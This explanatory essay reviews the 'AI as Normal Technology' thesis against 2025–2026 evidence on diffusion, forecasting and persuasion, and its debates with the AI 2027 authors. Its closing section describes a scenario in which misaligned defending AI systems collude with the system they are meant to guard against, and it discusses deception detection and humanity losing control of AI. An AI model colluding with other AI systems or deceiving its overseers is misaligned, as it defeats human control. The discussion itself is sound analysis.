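# How the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" answered the AI advances of 2025 and 2026

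## What does it mean to call AI a normal technology?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence may come to matter as much as electricity, but that its large effects on economies and societies will take decades, because products, working habits, organisations and laws change much more slowly than AI models improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. They wrote against the expectation, common in Silicon Valley, that AI will soon exceed human abilities in all areas ("superintelligence") and remake the world within a few years.

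Kapoor and Narayanan were already known as debunkers. Their newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil*, and their 2024 book of the same name dealt with AI applications that do not work and perhaps cannot. One of the book's main targets was predictive AI, which institutions use to make decisions based on estimates of, for example, whether a defendant will miss a trial or a student will drop out. Their 2025 essay is instead about the medium-term future of AI that does work. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* to match the essay, and they have since published most of their replies to events there. A book-length version of the argument is due in 2027.

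### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things by the label. They describe present AI as a tool and think it is unhelpful to picture it as a humanlike mind. They predict that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and that the economic transformation will take decades. They also prescribe that people stay in control of AI, which they think is possible without drastic government intervention or a technical breakthrough.

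Readers can check the description against today's systems and the prediction against later events, but the prescription could be sound even if the prediction is wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they accept that human choices could still lead to radically different futures, including the fast one. The original essay gives no probabilities and describes what they consider the median outcome.

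The word "normal" has caused much confusion, because a normal technology in this sense can still have large and unpredictable effects. The essay's second sentence counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that he was not talking about a hammer or a toothbrush, and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cars and social media had effects that nobody predicted from how they worked, and chatbot companions have already surprised most observers. The authors concede that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to distance themselves from the idea that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology.

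Critics still object to the word "normal". In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critic cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most of a company's big decisions to AI systems, and asks in what sense that would be normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic grants that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, though it weakens the case for the label more than the prediction of slow change. AI could be unlike anything before it and still take decades to work through an economy, as long as the slow steps in that process don't speed up.

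"AI as Normal Technology" argues for its policies separately from its forecast of slow diffusion, so a reader can accept the timetable and still reject the policy. Kapoor and Narayanan focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, which humans have gained through tools and knowledge with little change in biology. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Against misuse, they argue that spam filters, browser protections and staff training do more good than restrictions on the model, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing. They therefore favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against AI harms instead of restricting who may have the technology. Slow diffusion does not support this part of the argument because, as they wrote in May 2026, an attacker can do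 harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

### From invention to adaptation

The timetable comes from research on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy as more people and firms adopt it. In the essay, *invention* means the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products that people and firms can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one. In later presentations, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and *adaptation*, the reorganisation of work and institutions around the technology. The table's examples and measures come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, and its speed limits come partly from the essay.

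| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around popular ideas; computing power and cost |
| Innovation | AI code editors | "Uplift" studies of how much a product helps professionals | Poor reliability; the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
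| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that invention has limits of its own. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before those networks came to dominate the field, and publishing more papers does not necessarily produce more new ideas. But the paper treats these limits as a side issue, because its argument does not depend on invention being slow.

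At the innovation stage, the difficulty is the gap between capability (what a system can do under test conditions) and reliability (how consistently and safely it does it). AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data for improving the technology. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. The problem is milder in ordinary firms, but much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning sector by sector, and sometimes company by company.

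People are slow to adopt a new product even when it is free and online. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already spotted.

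This evidence comes from predictive AI, the subject of the earlier book. A hospital buys a sepsis tool through a long official process, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Generative AI may not meet the same resistance, at least outside high-stakes work.

Adaptation is the slowest stage in the authors' account because it often requires many parties to coordinate. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan speculates that firms may one day write their own software instead of buying it. He said in 2026 that adaptation had not really started, even in the software industry.

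### Why a jump in capability need not become a jump in the economy

Suppose, for illustration, that invention takes two years, product development one, early adoption four and adaptation twenty, for a total of 27 years. If researchers cut invention to a week, the whole sequence would still take about 25 years. This is why "AI as Normal Technology" claims that its case for slow impact holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit.

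A second mechanism is that a task becomes cheap once a machine does it, and people move to work that machines do not yet do, including work that does not exist today. The set of valuable human tasks therefore keeps shifting, so a single advance cannot easily automate a large part of the economy at once.

The sum in the example holds only if the four durations are independent of one another, and the two camps disagree about whether they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions. On the fast view, advanced systems could adapt themselves to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the bottlenecks to their own deployment. Better models would then shorten adoption and adaptation as well as invention, and the twenty years in the example might become five. On the slow view, regulatory approval, legal liability, change management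 and missing infrastructure hold adoption back however capable the system is. Narayanan's favourite example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. That example is strong for drugs but weaker for work already done entirely on a computer, where fewer of the obstacles are physical or legal.

### How factories took up electricity

For historical support, "AI as Normal Technology" relies above all on the economic historian Paul David, who studied the electrification of American factories. A steam-age factory had one huge engine, and gears and belts carried its power around the building. When electricity arrived, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory much as it was, which brought only small gains in efficiency.

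Electricity's real advantage was that it could go wherever a machine needed it. Machines no longer had to stand where the belts reached, so owners could lay out the floor in the order of production, which the assembly line required. To do this, they needed different buildings and new ways of controlling the flow of work. Workers gained more autonomy, which called for different hiring and training, and new labour laws followed. Nobody could plan all these changes in advance, so firms across many industries had to work them out by experiment. Narayanan sees the same mistake in talk of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees. Using generators as drop-in replacements had disappointing results, and he expects the real gains from AI to come only after people have redesigned the work.

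The usual figure for the delay is 40 years. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. That share reached half about 40 years after the start of the electrical age. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, gets nearly half a century because he counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s.

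If motors drove so little machinery in 1899, then for the first half of the period most factories had hardly begun to use electricity, let alone struggled to reorganise around it. The forty years therefore include both slow adoption and slow adaptation, and we can't tell from them how long adaptation would have taken if adoption had been quick. This matters because AI reaches its users far faster than motors reached factory floors. Electrification is good evidence that useful reorganisation comes late and by trial and error, but it is a poor guide to how many years that takes.

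Other technologies followed a similar course at different speeds. The historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam lifted British productivity only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first too small a share of the economy to affect the total (reported in IMF, 2025). Computers took less time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity surged in the late 1990s.

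### The rival scenario and the new systems

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several co-authors in the same month as the essay. In it, AI systems at a leading American company take over the programming and then the research needed to build better AI. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence follows within a few years. In one ending humanity loses control of it and dies out, and in the other the developers slow down in time. This feedback loop runs inside a few laboratories, so it does not depend on hospitals or law firms reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on powerful AI lie mostly outside the laboratory.

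Two kinds of AI system have since challenged the argument of "AI as Normal Technology". A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. Their largest gains were on problems with clear right answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with limited human input. It consists of a model and a "scaffold", the surrounding software that gives the model memory and access to tools. Claude Code, for instance, is a scaffold for Anthropic's Claude models.

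In Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme, a reasoning model belongs to invention, a coding agent is a product, and the agent's spread among programmers is early adoption. The difference matters because they can accept almost any news about invention without changing their minds. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they warned new sympathisers that a weak release was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. They called their thesis "almost tautological" for those who share its premises.

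"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Laboratory results can't refute that prediction, but evidence of how AI is used and what it does to the economy could. The prediction would be in serious doubt if industries reorganised around AI within a few years, if courts and hospitals gave consequential decisions to the newest models soon after release, or if productivity leapt shortly after capability did. The slow change in economic statistics so far supports the prediction less than it seems to, because, as advocates of rapid diffusion point out, electricity also went decades without measurable productivity gains and still proved transformative. Evidence is hardest to interpret when a product spreads quickly through one profession and nobody yet knows whether the rest of the economy will follow. The question is which new facts of 2025 and 2026 the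 argument could fairly accommodate and which should have counted against it.

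## What did the authors predict in 2025, and which predictions can already be tested?

Kapoor and Narayanan meant their 2025 predictions to show whether AI was "behaving like normal technology", but they gave no deadlines or probabilities. Elsewhere in the essay, they argue that probability estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because there is no record of past cases, as insurers have for car accidents, and no precise model, as poker players have for their game.

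"AI as Normal Technology" describes a median outcome. In the usual sense of the word, that means faster change is about as likely as slower change, so a single surprise can hardly refute the essay. It gives no range around the median, which makes it impossible to tell how much faster change would have to be to contradict it. Any test therefore has to rely mainly on the essay's more specific predictions. Because the essay sets no deadlines, the second and third columns below are inferences from its wording.

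| Prediction in the essay | What would count against it | When a fair test is possible |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events | AI clearly and repeatedly beats the best human teams | Now |
| The same holds for persuading people to act against their own interest | AI gets people to harm themselves more often than skilled humans can | Now, in principle |
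| "Slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | Hospitals or courts rely on the newest models soon after release | Several years |
| Automation of AI research will grow gradually, without one decisive moment | A sudden break in the pace of AI research | Several years |
| A growing percentage of human jobs and tasks will consist of controlling AI | Firms drop human oversight and prosper | Several years to a decade |
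| AI will affect different sectors at different times | Machines take over much of the economy at once | Decades to confirm |
| Transformative economic and social effects will take decades | Output leaps within a few years | Decades to confirm |

An abrupt economic change could quickly disprove the economic predictions, but an ordinary economy can confirm them only slowly, because many people who expect an abrupt change also expect the economy to look ordinary until shortly before it. For high-stakes work, the authors named the adoption rate of new applications as a key figure to track. In 2025 they knew of no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

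The prediction that a growing percentage of jobs will involve AI control is the hardest to score. "AI as Normal Technology" defines control to include auditing systems before use, monitoring them in operation and limiting what they can reach. It compares this to the change in factory work, much of which now consists of programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. But it also says that telling an AI system exactly what one wants may count as control. Nearly every office job that uses AI would then qualify, and the percentage could rise whatever else happened.

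The prediction also includes a stronger claim, that market forces will keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. The authors' evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and dropped out. A few companies in one industry are weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy, and the authors cite social media as a case where the market arguably did not reward safety.

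Outside the essay, Narayanan made one commitment with a date. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The report is second-hand, and people could disagree about what "out of the box" means.

### Are trained people already close to the limit?

The predictions about forecasting and persuasion rest on an argument about what limits human performance. Kapoor and Narayanan object to placing species on a line of increasing intelligence with AI far beyond humans, as people who expect superintelligence often do, because they think nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale. In their view, human power comes more from knowledge and tools than from biology, so modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense already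 "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They regard AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind *AI 2027*, lists this among six theses it disputes, summarizing it as the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Even if tools explain all past gains in human power, it does not follow that a person always adds something to the tool. *AI as Normal Technology* itself gives the example of chess, where a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Its authors attribute this to speed. They think that few real tasks need such fast calculation, and that when one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers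 build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

For many other tasks, the authors propose a different limit, *irreducible error*, which even the best forecaster can't avoid because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, illustrates this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². No forecaster can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 when *p* is 70%. Someone who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, and a perfect machine could improve on that by only 0.01. If trained people are already this close to the limit, AI can do only slightly better than they do.

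However, *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. An election outcome may look 70% likely to someone who follows the national news and 95% likely to someone who has read every local result. That extra knowledge lowers the first term from 0.21 to less than 0.05. The limit for a person with a few evenings to spare therefore doesn't apply to a system that can read almost everything published on the question.

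Both predictions support the essay's claim that people can stay in control of AI. The authors say control is much more tractable if AI cannot far outperform people who use AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". If both predictions failed, that argument would be weaker, but the essay's other main claim, that AI will spread slowly, would be unaffected.

### AI against the best human forecasters

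"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, "say elections". It adds "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The prediction would hold if AI only matched trained humans, and would fail if AI were clearly better. The most convincing test would compare AI with a team that has such tools. The authors also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where, for example, events that someone calls 70% likely don't happen about 70% of the time.

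The best human forecasters are hard to beat. Superforecasters are people with a far better record than average in predicting world events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were evidently far from the limit of what anyone can predict, but it was unclear whether superforecasters had reached it.

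Early in 2026, professional forecasters still outperformed AI. That February, Metaculus (2026), a platform for forecasting public events, launched a benchmark that gives major AI models a standard prompt and scores their probability forecasts on questions whose answers are not yet known. Metaculus projected that AI would pass its general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

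Specialised systems got close sooner. These put a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten asked one from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had launched three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Other developers have models from different companies debate a question, or give them data from behind paywalls, according to Hindustan Times. Developers can also rerun a system on old questions, with only the information available at the time, and use its mistakes to improve it. People can't practise this way because they remember the outcomes.

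In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

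The ForecastBench result is compatible with the prediction because it shows equal performance, not better performance. The Cup result is harder to reconcile with it, but luck can play a large part in a single season. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author is a forecaster working with the AI company Preseen, likens recent tournament wins to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head tests. The Cup also ranks its entrants individually, so it did not test AI against a team that pools its judgement.

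The questions also went beyond geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a Slovenian newspaper report, gives as examples the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not travelled on a particular ship. On the other hand, top human forecasters already use AI for research, according to Telling the Future, so some of the humans who lost in September may have had better help than the "simple automated tools" the essay mentioned.

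Profits on prediction markets are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they appear. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. People heard about this return, the sixth-best in the site's history, because it was so extreme. FutureSearch's gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio is more ordinary, but a few months are too short to separate skill from luck. Companies that sell forecasts also make many of the boldest claims. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of FutureSearch says the firm's own superforecaster knows AI will surpass him.

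AI still seems to trail top human forecasters on conditional questions, such as how cutting police budgets would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, says AI matches or beats top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models only about six months behind specialised ones. But when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, and the experts thought it still trailed top superforecasters. Answers to conditional questions would probably be more useful to governments than election odds. But "AI as Normal Technology" used elections as its example, and those are traditional forecasting questions, so AI's weakness on conditional questions does little to defend the prediction.

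A better test is whether AI keeps improving and pulls away in the year or two after it matches the best humans. If those humans are near the limit set by irreducible error, AI scores should level off soon after reaching theirs. The newsletter Telling the Future gives some reason to expect AI to pull away. Current systems cannot open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability, so they have obvious room to improve. They can also do in half an hour research that would take the newsletter's author a week.

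*AI is Not Normal Technology* says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. It is too early to say that the forecasting prediction has been falsified, but it seems quite plausible that it soon will be, given that the same author at Telling the Future thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

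Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They call this condition critical, and it makes the prediction narrower than many summaries of it. They criticise an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, because some of its tests only asked people what they believed and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any AI involved. Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

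The main evidence since then is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

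The human side had many advantages. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
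|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only one point, which could be chance. (The lead of 4.1 points comes from the coaching experiment alone. On the same basis, the AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached.)

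The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how much opinions moved. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

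In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with one of 18 canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

This does not test the prediction as written. People give up nothing when they change their opinion in a survey, and asking them to give up part of £1 for a good cause is the kind of test the authors had already rejected when the stake was twenty times larger. They can make this objection without changing their criteria, because it was in the essay from the start.

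The study does count against the reasoning behind the prediction. "AI as Normal Technology" named persuasion as an area where humans are near the limit, yet none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average. It also treated speed as irrelevant to most real tasks, but speed seems to account for most of the AI's advantage in written argument. The authors did say they were unsure how much to allow for people's limited patience in persuasion. They might treat slow typing the same way, but AI systems are not made to type slowly outside experiments.

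The result also bears on the claim that knowledge and tools limit people more than biology does. The coached debaters learned a lot about how the AI argued, but it hardly helped them. A tool could close the gap, but the obvious tool is an AI system that writes the messages. The debater would then mostly be approving its messages, like a chess player who accepts a program's moves.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor human conversations had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and an AI system might be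 less persuasive with people who never agreed to the conversation.

A short-lived effect can still be enough when someone decides on the spot. Suppose an AI system persuades an auditor to approve a faulty plan. The auditor isn't knowingly acting against their own interest and may believe they are doing the job well. So for human control, the finding that people could not tell true claims from false ones may matter more than the self-interest condition. Testing that condition directly would mean leading volunteers into real harm, which an ethics board is unlikely to approve, so the evidence may have to come from fraud records.

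## How did they answer AI 2027?

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, but they had not written it as a reply. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the timing was a coincidence, since the publication date was set by a symposium at the Knight Institute. Readers still treated the two texts as a pair, and the two sides have been answering each other since. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already argued in November 2024, before either text existed, on a podcast, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024).

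### Where the two chains part

| | *AI 2027* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI takes over programming at a leading AI company | Researchers find better methods, and models become more capable |
| Second | Research speeds up until AI does all of it | Companies turn models into products and learn from real use |
| Third | Automated research produces superintelligence | People and firms work out where the products help |
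| Fourth | Governments clear the way for AI-run factories, which transform the economy in about a year | Organisations, laws and norms change over decades |

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" both expect AI to write more and more of the world's code. They disagree about how soon AI could do all of AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is nowhere close, but their argument does not depend on the timing. The first step in "AI 2027" that they reject on principle is the one from automated research to superintelligence, because they think better technical design cannot remove the limits outside the laboratory.

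In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two such limits. The developers of a travel-booking agent can't learn from its failures until it fails in real conditions, and customers may not want it tested on them. A laboratory could program a hundred times faster and still have to wait just as long for the failures and for willing customers. Kokotajlo accepts that a superintelligent system would still have to learn from the real world, but he expects it to need less data than people do.

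The fourth step is a separate disagreement. Narayanan doubts that even superintelligence would transform the economy within a year or so.

### The debate of June 2025

Kokotajlo and Narayanan discussed both disagreements in the Bankless podcast episode *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (4 June 2025). Narayanan predicted that the world of 2027 would look more or less like the world of 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI improves very quickly inside AI companies during 2027 while the economy looks much the same, and the new factories go up in 2028.

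They then argued about what superintelligence would be. Narayanan said that few tasks are like chess, where computing power determines who wins, and that most are like writing. He said writing is limited by what writers know about the world, by readers' disagreement about what good writing is, and by how persuasive a text can be. Kokotajlo replied that his definition requires only an AI agent slightly better than the best humans at every important cognitive task. Narayanan asked why such a small advantage should cause dramatic growth.

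Kokotajlo's answer began with AI research, which his team thinks would go about 25 times faster once AI slightly surpassed the best researchers. They estimated this partly by asking people at AI companies how much their work would slow down if they had less computing power. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast as humans would have a thirtieth as much computing power relative to their pace, so the reported slowdown offsets part of the thirtyfold gain. Kokotajlo called the calculation hasty, and his team had done nothing similar for other fields.

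For the wider economy, he relied on comparisons. American factories switched from making cars to making planes in the Second World War, and SpaceX seems to him to have progressed about five times as fast as Boeing. If superintelligent managers were another three to five times faster, he thinks a conversion on the wartime scale might take about a year.

Narayanan objected that making surgeons faster does little for a hospital if its other steps stay slow. The internet saved people trips to the library but did not make knowledge work ten times as productive, because looking things up was only one part of the job. Kokotajlo replied that people can often find a way around a bottleneck, and that wartime planners and SpaceX faced plenty of them too. He has a point, since he is comparing whole undertakings, not single steps. Still, a rocket company that can redesign its own factory has no control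 over how long a clinical trial or a court case takes.

The wartime comparison also holds only if governments would want such a conversion. Kokotajlo expects the companies to invoke China and get special economic zones with few regulations. Narayanan thinks a democracy can refuse, and that the public is worried enough about AI to support a refusal. He also feared that *AI 2027* could encourage the arms race it describes. Kokotajlo said this was his main concern too, and that he had gambled on publicity doing more good than harm. By this point they were mostly disagreeing about politics, because Kokotajlo's ending requires governments to provide factories and legal authority as well as superintelligence, and Narayanan's confidence depends on their choosing not to.

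They would therefore intervene at different times. Kokotajlo wants to act before any company has superintelligence, because he thinks the companies would win the political fight afterwards. Narayanan would rely on the hospitals, banks and law firms that decide what an AI system may do. He cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information. He expects this kind of liability to force firms to develop ways of controlling AI before they use it for anything serious. Kokotajlo thought that was a fair description of the present but doubted that companies in a race would invest enough in control. Narayanan conceded that if very powerful AI did arrive by the end of 2027, he would be "massively wrong on the timelines", and that the world would be in a bad position if control research had not sped up as well.

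Narayanan expected gradual automation in most jobs by 2030, with heavy displacement possible in some, but no large-scale replacement of workers. Kokotajlo thought the world would probably be radically different by then, with mines, factories and robots that could keep running without people. He had already moved his estimate for the key events from 2027 to 2028.

Kapoor also debated Kokotajlo that year, and separately debated Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, which contrasts the two positions, traces Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on diffusion to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how diffusion shapes competition between great powers. Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared on stage together again in San Francisco in 2026. Hard Fork (2026), the *New York Times* podcast that hosted them, still presented Kapoor as expecting gradual diffusion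 and Kokotajlo as expecting an unprecedented acceleration "just around the corner".

### The written criticism and the replies

In July 2025, AI Futures Project published a reply by Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, challenging six claims in the essay. Kapoor and Narayanan declined to answer point by point because they thought Alexander had misidentified the central disagreement and that they would only talk past him in return. But the guide and the June debate contain answers to most of what he wrote.

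Alexander first argued that the essay focused on the most cautious users of AI, though the boldest will determine how fast it is adopted. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such figures often mix serious uses with mundane ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things. Alexander is right that doctors use AI without waiting for their hospitals, but doctors who ask it for a second opinion still make the decision themselves.

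He had a better argument, which does not depend on doctors. In *AI 2027* the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, without a regulator's approval, so slow diffusion through the economy does not delay this part of the scenario. To answer this argument, Kapoor and Narayanan have to rely on their other claim, that automated research would not produce superintelligence.

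"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This leaves a large gap in any answer to AI 2027, a scenario about a race between the United States and China.

The next dispute was about limits on how fast AI can advance. The essay's main example is the slow progress of self-driving cars. Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving itself can't require decades of practice. He blamed poor data efficiency, meaning that today's AI learns little from each example, and saw no reason why AI should stay worse at this than people. A commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that learners seem to draw on abilities they already have, so data efficiency alone may not explain why they learn quickly.

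Even a system that needed few examples would have to get them from somewhere. Alexander suggested that a sufficiently efficient system might learn a great deal about society from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations. It might, but it couldn't learn from them the effects of a drug that nobody has taken. His argument works better for skills that people can already demonstrate than for knowledge that nobody has yet, which is where the essay's argument is strongest.

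Alexander also addressed the essay's prediction that automation of AI research will grow gradually. His team agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but smooth growth can still be extremely fast. Calling the growth gradual therefore doesn't distinguish the two views unless someone specifies how gradual it will be.

On superintelligence, he asked why the limit of forecasting should be the level of today's best human forecasters. An observer in 1980 might have set it at the level of professional pundits, and one in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had never meant a fixed limit. They said better polling and better training improve forecasts, and some of that training may come from research with AI. They deny only that computing power gives AI the same decisive advantage in forecasting as in chess. This clarifies their prediction but makes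 it harder to score, because the people AI is compared with may now improve with AI's help.

The safety argument was about whether people can control AI without first solving *alignment*, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values. Alexander accepted that control is useful while AI is close to human level. But he argued that spam filters and staff training work because ordinary attackers have limited resources and the filter isn't secretly helping them. He thought a hostile superintelligence would be more like a foreign intelligence service, which no password will stop. Kapoor and Narayanan maintain in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan's reason, given in June, was that people can use other AI systems to detect deception, so the defences improve along with the systems they guard against. Alexander replied that if the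 AI systems used for defence are misaligned too, they may make a deal with the system they are guarding against, as the American and Chinese systems do in the worst ending of *AI 2027*.

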